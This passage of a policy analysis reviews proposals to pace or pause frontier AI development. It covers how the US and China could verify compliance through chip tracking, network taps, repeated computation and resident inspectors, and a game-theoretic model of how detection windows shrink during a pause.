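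It is less certain that automation will make AI improve faster. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026. IFP considers the other two claims plausible but hard to measure, and notes that the letter gives no specific evidence for any of them. The signatories know their companies' work firsthand, so their concern is worth investigating, but it does not replace published data.

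IFP proposes a narrower definition of "pacing", a term that could mean almost anything. Governments would first identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. Because this limit on research is conditional, it would impose little burden if the danger never appeared. However, nobody has yet set the thresholds, which is the hardest part.

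IFP recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to check compliance. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to extend the American lead and gain time. A longer lead could let the United States slow down more safely, but China has already objected to such controls, and tightening them may make China less willing to write the guidelines.

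### Lost benefits and concentrated power

The most obvious objection to any of these limits is that they would delay things people want, such as the faster economic growth and cures for diseases that IFP mentions. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful abilities and hurt companies and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other safe uses. This answers only part of the objection, because the general-purpose models that now help with many kinds of science would stop improving, possibly for decades.

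Alexander argues instead that Plan A's slow path would still be faster than most optimists expect, with growth of more than 10 per cent a year and a cure for cancer by 2035. These predictions come from a story in which America makes only good decisions, so they are weak evidence of how much a real treaty would slow progress. The better argument rests on the probability of extinction, and Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt. Someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could accept their reasoning and still reject the treaty, or prefer IFP's conditional limits.

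Critics also fear that a treaty would concentrate power. Governments would track chips, watch data centres and monitor what researchers work on, and an authoritarian state could use the same information against its opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider the alternative worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. IFP has a milder form of this worry, that a company that automated its research could keep much stronger models for itself than it sold to the public. But IFP also warns against creating a regulator that could entrench a few companies.

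The reply depends on superintelligence being close. If it is far off, a treaty would create new powers of surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that was not about to happen. Even if it is close, the draft would give two governments great authority over everyone else, since the United States and China could change the rules together without any other country's consent. A fixed term like the one Finke proposes would limit this power, because the other members would have to agree before the treaty could continue.

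## Could states that distrust each other verify compliance?

A government that accepted limits on frontier AI would want to know whether its rival's declared data centres followed the rules and whether the rival had undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, because full access to every declared site would not reveal an undeclared one. States could start on both problems with people and equipment they already have. Devices that check chips automatically without exposing the chip owners' secrets exist only as designs and pilot projects, and no known method reliably finds a small hidden cluster.

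| Step | Low-technology method | High-technology method | What works in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Inventories and sales records | Tracking of each new chip from the factory | Inventories, once a treaty requires them |
| Confirm the declarations | Inspectors, seals and cameras | Location reports from chips | Inspectors, but not location reports against a hostile state |
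| Look for undeclared sites | Informants, satellite images and power records | Software that sorts satellite images | Both find large sites and miss many small ones |
| Check what chips are doing | Inspectors who read logs, or switch chips off | Recorded network traffic and repeated computations | Inspectors, with the rest in pilots |
| Resolve doubts | Interviews and short-notice visits | Fresh analysis of stored records | Visits, which have treaty precedents |

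### Listing and counting the chips

AI inspectors would probably start as nuclear inspectors do, with a list of what a site contains. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of the nuclear material at a site, which the agency checks against its own measurements. A data centre's operator could confidentially submit a similar list of chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because no international body can demand such a list. A treaty could create a body with that power.

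Inspectors could check the lists against manufacturers' records. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because so few plants are involved.

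Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, untraced. Plan A assumes that governments would miss only 1.5 per cent. That is possible, because customs and intelligence services have information that public researchers lack, but nobody has demonstrated it.

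Smuggling also makes the lists politically awkward. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. An honest Chinese declaration would therefore not match American sales records, and it could expose the buyers and middlemen to prosecution in the United States. Washington might have to offer an amnesty to get an accurate list.

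Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. They could count the chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras. They could also put seals on cabinets. The seals would show whether anyone had opened a door, but would not prevent it. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper by the institute's researchers concludes that such visits could begin almost immediately, perhaps modeled on the START inspections.

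The high-technology alternative is for each chip to confirm its own location. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow this to a region, though not to a building. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, and MIRI warns that manufacturers did not design today's chips to protect that key from a well-resourced attacker. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that developers can also rent computing power in another country, so a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Location reports could help a company notice that some of its chips are missing, but a government should not yet rely on them to check a rival.

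### Looking for sites that nobody declared

A government can do much of this search without the other side's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five sources of evidence: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy use, customs records and financial transactions. It counts all five as national technical means, a broader use of the term than usual.

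Large data centres are conspicuous because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they draw about 10 megawatts day and night and need large equipment to cool them. In the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s looks much more like an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image-sorting program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

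Electricity records have the same limitation, and inspectors would usually have to get them from the rival's power companies. By one estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough to investigate one by one, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

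Public information also covers much less of China's computing than of America's. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its database covered 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, but only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Krawec recommends a public database of AI news, patents, shipping records and company announcements, modelled on one that the nuclear agency updates twice a day. Researchers could build it without government consent, though it would depend on what companies and officials choose to publish.

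Searching for hidden chips should become less important over time if inspectors track every new chip, because a hidden stock could no longer grow and its chips would gradually become outdated. But more efficient algorithms would let the same chips do more, so the danger would not necessarily shrink.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Chips that are switched off are the easiest to check, because they use no power and inspectors can seal the room. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on such checks where other methods leave doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the last resort for any declared site, because an operator can cut the electricity to the whole building from one point.

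Most proposals let companies keep serving customers with existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this from training new ones. They could read the operator's logs and measure power use and network traffic, since large training runs require chips to exchange a lot of data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the electric current a chip draws. MIRI cautions that such indirect signs are hard to make reliable when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

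Repeating part of the work is more exact. The operator records each job, and the inspector reruns a random sample with the same programs and data to see whether the results match. Suppose a site runs a million jobs a day and misdescribes one in 10,000. An inspector who repeated 30,000 jobs, or 3 per cent, would catch at least one false description about 95 per cent of the time. An operator who cheated two days running would escape detection about once in 400 attempts. These odds apply only to jobs that the operator has recorded, so inspectors also need to know that the record is complete.

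*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how far such methods could go under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would rapidly get more out of each chip. It also assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even that work in detail.

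The report finds that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, though some would need large investments. For example, states could already verify a project in which they pooled resources. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The report is much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where secrecy and technical limits are both obstacles. It rates the prospects for verifying them as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of work. Any check on the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would face the same obstacles. The report also finds that governments can improve the prospects for a later agreement by starting research and changing policy now.

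Preparation time depends on where the checking equipment goes. Harack and colleagues expect new features inside AI chips to take several years, because companies must redesign the chips and then replace a large share of those in use. Equipment outside the chip, such as a monitor on a network cable, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Some current chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result, but the UN board doubts that it is secure against every state. The experts the board consulted gave estimates for hardware checks between rivals that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

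### Fitting checks to existing data centres

Cankaya's June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system meant to avoid the need for new chips. It assumes that each government would attack the system if it could. Under the proposal, neither the United States nor China would have to trust the other's processors.

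The proposed system works in five steps:

1. Small devices called network taps copy the data entering and leaving a group of servers. They turn it into hashes, short strings of characters that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal what it is.
2. Both governments receive the hashes, while the data stays in the data centre.
3. The inspecting government later picks some hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed room on its own premises.
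4. Two computers in the room, one trusted by each government, separately repeat the work and check whether the rules allow it.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. Otherwise the two governments investigate.

The operator has already handed over the hashes, so it cannot later invent a record to hide a violation. The governments would jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that send the same signal to both. Cankaya thinks complex chips that both rivals trust are out of reach. Nuclear disarmament researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

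Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Network taps should account for little of this cost. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site. The links between chips inside the building carry far more data and are harder to record. The system would also need computers to repeat the work, and guards or cameras to make sure nobody rewired it.

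Rerunning an AI computation does not always produce identical results, which complicates comparing the outputs. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes that inspectors measure how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry the results of undeclared work.

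The proposal is a draft that Cankaya published to attract criticism, and the technology is at an early stage. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that combines taps and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results, including failures. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026) reports on a method that erases a computer's memory to prove that it holds nothing undeclared. The company estimates that this would take about 24 hours for one of Nvidia's newer computing units, or about 43 minutes if inspectors ignored permanent storage. The full wipe is tolerable for an occasional check but too slow for a daily one.

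Progress since July 2025 therefore gives little support to the hope that equipment will be ready within months. But it does not disprove the estimate, because Harack and colleagues assumed a concentrated effort that no government has yet made.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) that governments need not wait for any of this equipment. They proposed that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of chip use.

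AI companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, so providing access might be fairly simple. Inspectors could use AI to search the records and then examine anything suspicious themselves. This would let them check rules that are hard to express as a number of operations. They could see whether AI agents were designing new models without supervision, how long the agents worked unattended, and what skills a company was training into its models, none of which can be measured with a power meter.

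Sceptics reply that no company or government would expose so much to a rival. Choussat and Khoja answer that the rival can probably steal the information anyway, because employees change jobs, discuss discoveries on internal message boards and might be bribed or coerced. They compare their plan with the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because those inspectors could count warheads without seeing how they worked, while an inspector who reads an AI company's code can learn how to build its models. Legal access could still give a rival much more than theft, which is slow, uncertain and incomplete. The United States, still the leading country in late 2026, would lose most. The plan is persuasive if both governments think an unchecked race is more dangerous than giving away their companies' methods. It would also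 be useful in an emergency, with no time to install anything else.

Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by auditing chip manufacturers and comparing their sales with the declared stock. This search would face the same gaps in past records as any other.

### What an inspection can give away

Model weights are the most obvious secret, but they are large files, so guards and network monitors have a reasonable chance of noticing an attempt to remove them. The methods behind a model may be harder to protect, because an important improvement can be a small idea that an inspector remembers after a single conversation. Records of how people use a model could also reveal military plans. Inspections that let a state prove its compliance could therefore expose its secrets, which is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman identified in earlier arms control.

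Chemical weapons inspections use managed access to help protect the host's secrets. The host may cover sensitive equipment, remove documents and turn off computer screens, and may let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It must then try to answer their questions in some other way. At an AI company, inspectors might count chips and check cables without seeing the code. They could ask for details of a training run only if its power use or duration did not match the declaration.

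Managed access works best when whatever raises suspicion can be seen from a distance. It works less well for finding out whether a company has used a forbidden training method, because someone or something must examine the method. Cankaya's sealed room is meant for such examinations. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and guard together. Programs approved by both sides would examine the secret data there, and each side would see only the result.

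With a shared building, neither country would have to accept the other's computers on its territory, but both countries' secrets would be in one place. Cankaya's design keeps each country's secrets at home, which may appeal more to companies and intelligence agencies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that could do the recording in either arrangement.

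Military computing is the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections would expose less. They also suggest research on data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed locations. Inspection results could reach the other side after a delay, when the information had less military value, but the delay would also give a cheating state more time.

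Technology cannot settle whether Chinese officials may inspect a company that works for the Pentagon. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), a critique of Plan A, argues that common danger leaves open questions such as who may access sites with military links, who keeps the technological lead, and who receives the gains. Better equipment could make concessions on these points less risky, but the US and Chinese governments would still have to agree on them.

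### Research that needs only a few chips

Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty that Scher helped write would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small, and he knows of no way to find all such clusters.

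A ban on frontier AI research would be hard to verify, but several factors would help. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and most researchers would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but he calls this speculative.

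He lists 28 possible ways to check or support compliance. The most useful against secret projects are whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, both long established. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. It is uncertain how well this would work in China, where an engineer who contacted foreign inspectors would be taking a great personal risk.

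To monitor known companies, Scher favours software that reads code and research records and alerts a human only when it finds something suspicious. Resident inspectors, like those stationed at American nuclear power plants since 1978, could support it. Companies could also register research plans in advance. Interviews and signed statements would be easy to introduce, but the software needs more development.

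One of the more promising ideas is to inspect large data centres to limit what a state could gain from secret research in small ones. Inspectors would review the code for every large training run and ask where any unfamiliar method had come from. A secret team might discover a better method on a few chips, but using it in a monitored data centre would attract attention. Inspections would not stop the research itself, and they would fail if the team also had a large hidden site.

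AI systems that can do AI research would make verification harder. A secret project currently needs skilled people, who may talk, resign or defect. Once AI could do their work, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the greatest difficulty, and suggests preventing the spread of models that can carry out AI research. Inspectors could monitor these models more closely than human researchers without raising the same privacy objections, but only on chips they knew about.

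Checks on people could also do harm, even under an agreement made in good faith. A government could monitor researchers' computers or search their homes to target dissidents and legitimate scientists. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to activities that use thousands of chips for months. This would leave ordinary researchers alone, but it would not cover experiments on eight chips. States that ban small-scale research by treaty must either monitor many more people or accept that some will break the rules.

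### Who should do the inspecting?

In treaties with only two members, rivals have usually inspected each other. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) analyzes data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

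One study found that two-country treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and on inspectors from an international organisation 5 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used international inspectors 47 per cent of the time. International inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals. But all ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-country treaties.

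These figures show which methods governments chose, not which ones caught cheating, and some are based on few cases. Still, they suggest how arrangements for AI might develop. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could begin with American and Chinese inspectors and a promise not to obstruct each other's satellites. If dozens of countries joined, a permanent organisation would be easier to manage than hundreds of pairs of inspection teams, and governments would find it harder to dismiss its findings as a rival's propaganda. Keeping the protection for satellites in the larger treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, would be new.

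One proposal is for an organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looks wrong. It might struggle to recruit those inspectors, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The rules would also need frequent revision because AI changes within months, whereas the procedures for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997.

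### When a check fails

Inspectors cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the operator cheated. If a repeated computation gives the wrong answer, the operator may have lied, but a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software could also be the cause. Cankaya warns that if inspectors were too forgiving, a cheat could blame everything on malfunctions, but if they treated every error as a violation, an agreement would soon collapse.

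Even rare errors would matter because inspectors would run so many checks. Suppose accidental faults spoil one repeated job in 100,000. A site where inspectors repeated 30,000 jobs a day would produce about two false alarms a week, and a hundred such sites would produce about 30 a day. Operators and inspectors would need to test the system together beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like and how often they occur.

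The two governments could also agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds. Inspectors might first repeat the job on different equipment, then ask for records from the hours around it, and finally interview the staff or visit the site at short notice. Each stage would reveal more of the operator's secrets, so inspectors would have to show why one stage had not settled the matter before moving to the next. If the operator kept the original data, inspectors could re-examine it years later with better software. The Iraqi case suggests adding a rule for refusals, since a government may turn inspectors away to protect its leader or a military secret unrelated to the treaty. A smaller team, or inspectors from a third country, might then look instead.

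Someone must also be willing to start the investigation, but governments have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections, especially when the suspect has a powerful protector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unexplained changes in computing activity automatically trigger a visit, so that no state has to accuse another. With 30 false alarms a day, a single mismatch would be a poor trigger. Several mismatches at one site, or a single mismatch that coincided with an unexplained rise in power use, would be a better reason to send inspectors.

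## How quickly must a violation be found and answered?

Detecting a breakout does little good once the cheating state has overtaken its rival. Inspectors therefore have to find a violation early enough for the government they report to to act. American officials who assessed START in 1989 distinguished three tasks: collecting the information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having a countermeasure ready in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much time rivals would have during a pause in frontier AI development, and how long they could keep the pause going.

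### How a follower catches up

In the model, a leader has the most capable AI and a follower is six months behind. Both promise to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research, and the main danger is that the follower secretly keeps improving its AI's capabilities. The follower's catch-up time is the number of months it would need to match a leader that has stopped. The leader also needs time to restart, so the response window is the catch-up time minus that delay.

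The follower can do its own research, and it can learn from the leader, for example by using the leader's algorithms or training on the output of its models. Gan calls this learning diffusion. In slightly simplified notation, the follower's progress is:

dB/dt = a·e^(γt)·r(B) + δ·(A − B)

A and B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, on a scale from 0, where AI can automate software engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The left side is the follower's rate of progress, with time t in months. The first term on the right is the follower's own research, which starts at a basic speed, a, and grows at the rate γ as the country acquires more chips. The factor r(B) reflects the help that AI gives to AI research, which is ten times as productive when B is 1 as when B is 0. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap between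 the two countries each month and falls to zero once the follower catches up.

In the baseline example, the gap is 0.058 when the pause begins. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first that is about 0.0062 a month, and the follower's own research adds about 0.0014, so diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the initial progress. Catching up takes 12 months, compared with less than eight if the follower kept its initial speed. It slows down because it has less and less to learn from a leader that has stopped, and relies increasingly on its own slower research.

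The six-month and 12-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Finke uses a similar lead of about seven months. The 81 per cent is calculated to fit the six-month and 12-month figures, and nobody has measured it. In a version of the model where the follower's own research never speeds up, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94 per cent and an eight-month lead a share of 58 per cent.

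### Why the time shrinks

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. After two years of perfect compliance the gap is still 0.058, but a follower that started cheating then would do its own research four times as fast as at the beginning, and would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

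A deadline that suits the first month of an agreement is therefore too long later on. Suppose the two governments set up inspections that can find any breakout within a year. The follower starts cheating in month 12, and inspectors discover it ten months later. The inspectors have met the one-year deadline, but the follower overtook the leader about six weeks before they discovered the cheating.

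### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Faster detection is expensive, and the model limits what governments will pay for it. Using the earlier notation for the repeated game, the payoffs are T = 3.2 for a breakout the rival does not answer in time, R = 2.5 for joint restraint, P = 1 for a race and S = 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it restarts and both countries race.

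A follower that cheats therefore receives 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the leader catches it in time, compared with 2.5 for complying. It has no reason to cheat once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5.

Monitoring has to provide that 32 per cent chance within the response window. If the window halves, monitoring must be twice as intensive, and Gan assumes that this doubles the cost. With the baseline numbers, the cost to each country is about 10.3 divided by the window in months. Each country gains 1.5 from joint restraint compared with a race, so it will accept a cost of at most 1.5, which corresponds to a window of 6.89 months. If the leader can restart immediately, the cost reaches this limit in month 18.9.

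| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

By month 24 the two governments could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Deterrence in this sense is weaker than most governments would want. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent the full 1.5 at the start, monitoring would catch a breakout in time only about 49 per cent of the time. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent would require spending about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. A government that thought a successful breakout would be fatal might not accept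 such odds, even if its rival had very little reason to cheat.

Ending a pause early would also lose much of its benefit. In Gan's simulations, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a joint pause of 12 months and 7 per cent after one of 24 months. The probability falls because safety research continues during the pause. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country safely finishes developing its AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the probability after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

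### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 12.0 months | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 months | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 months | 13.8 months | Never |
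| The leader takes two months to restart | 12.0 months | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 6.9 months | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable without changing how fast anyone could cheat. Gan assumes this research would lower the risk of catastrophe under joint restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent. That makes breaking the agreement less tempting and inspections worth more, so the two countries can tolerate a shorter window. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

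Halving the cost of monitoring helps more. The proposed pause in the example lasts 36 months, and a new breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. Cheaper monitoring therefore protects almost the whole pause. But the costs are in the same invented units as the payoffs, so nobody can tell whether a real system of network taps and inspectors would count as cheap or expensive.

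A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement's last month falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a second month of delay brings it to 10.9. Each month that ministers spend arguing over an inspectors' report would therefore shorten the agreement by about four months. The step-by-step investigations that protect an operator's secrets also add to the delay, though a government could shorten it somewhat by preparing to restart while the investigation continues.

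A follower whose AI was six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader, so the size of the visible lead is a poor guide to how much time the leader has. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could start an agreement, but according to Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

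### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause, from about 2035 to 2040, would last far longer than 18.9 months. If the baseline numbers applied throughout, a follower that broke out at the end would need only about five weeks to catch up. For cooperation to remain worthwhile until then, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by a factor of about six.

That comparison is too harsh on Plan A in one respect. Gan's follower cheats with its entire research programme, whereas Plan A's inspectors would be watching the declared data centres, so a secret project would have only the 1.5 per cent of chips that governments had failed to trace. If it had 1.5 per cent of the follower's research compute and could not add to it, by the same equation it would take about 33 months to catch up, and this time would not shrink as the pause went on. It would probably take longer in practice, because this estimate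 assumes that such a small project could learn from the leader as quickly as a national programme could.

A government could also expel the inspectors and use all its data centres openly. Its rival would know immediately, but near the end of the five years it would have only about five weeks to restart. The AI Futures Project proposes a remedy it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, he would want the countries to destroy the data centres built since it began. If they could do this at once, the follower would return to its original research capacity and the leader would regain its 12-month window. The threat of destruction would not slow an undetected breakout.

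Plan A is also weaker than the baseline example because it has no lasting leader. With all research published, the two countries might be equals by 2035. Between equals, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead took as much progress as full-speed development brings in its first 12 months, Gan finds that cooperation would last until month 12.4. If it took only six months' progress, the countries could not sustain an agreement at all. Plan A's openness could therefore leave each government less time to respond to the other.

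### How far to trust the dates

Gan treats the leader as losing its strategic position when the follower overtakes it, but in the simulated race the leader can still finish first. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is more than seven times as fast. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack. If only finishing first matters, the follower in this example gains little by cheating, and the agreement could last much longer. James Fearon's doubts about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power also suggest that a temporary lead may not be decisive.

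The payoffs are also assumptions, and small changes to them can affect how long the agreement lasts. The baseline assumes each country would have half the control over the outcome of a race. If the leader could expect 60 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperation and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

Fear of a shared catastrophe gives rivals a reason to agree, but it can also leave them unwilling to respond when one of them cheats. The model's payoffs assume a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, although the simulated risk is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the leader's threat to join it to be credible, but the rising cost of monitoring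 ends cooperation in month 10.4. If the risk is only 28 per cent, avoiding a race is worth less and cooperation fails almost immediately.

The model is less sensitive to how fast AI improves. Doubling the time for full-speed development from 18 to 36 months moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The source of the follower's progress matters far more. If diffusion supplies 61 per cent of that progress instead of 81, cooperation lasts until month 8, and if it supplies 41 per cent, until month 2.5. Better security against theft would lengthen the window for cooperation if the follower simply learned less, by 2.9 months if diffusion halved, but would shorten it if the follower made up for the loss with its own research.

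The leader could also cheat, and the baseline overstates how long the follower would have to respond. It fixes that time at 12 months throughout, although the leader's compute also grows. If a secret American programme needed 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to become decisive, the follower's time to respond would shrink faster than the leader's, and cooperation would end in month 12.4.

The model's cost of monitoring includes the resources spent but not the secrets revealed, so it leaves out the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. In the baseline, the required intensity of monitoring rises by about 70 per cent between the start of the pause and month 18, so governments would have to reveal most when a breakout had become easiest. If they valued the lost secrets as highly as the money, the real cost of monitoring would be double, and there would be no agreement. The model also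 assumes that every finding is true and public, so it excludes the false alarms that real inspectors would have to deal with.

The game also omits some factors that favour cooperation. It covers one round of decisions, so it leaves out the value of renewing an agreement year after year, which sustains restraint in the repeated game. Inspections may also become cheaper with practice.

The date of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration, and negotiators should not plan around it. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust. Gan proves that this happens whenever the capability gap stays fixed, the follower can do some research of its own, and its research capacity keeps growing. In every variation on the rivals' strength and stakes that began with a window, the window was shorter after 24 months than at the start. Inspection deadlines that tighten each year would suit any of these cases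 better than a single standard.

### Limiting chips as well

Growing compute shortens the window, so a treaty could limit that growth. If both countries stopped adding chips on the day the pause began and the rest of the example stayed the same, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, even years later. The rising cost of monitoring would no longer determine when the pause had to end. A later freeze would help less. If it began after the first year, the catch-up time would settle at a little over 10 months.

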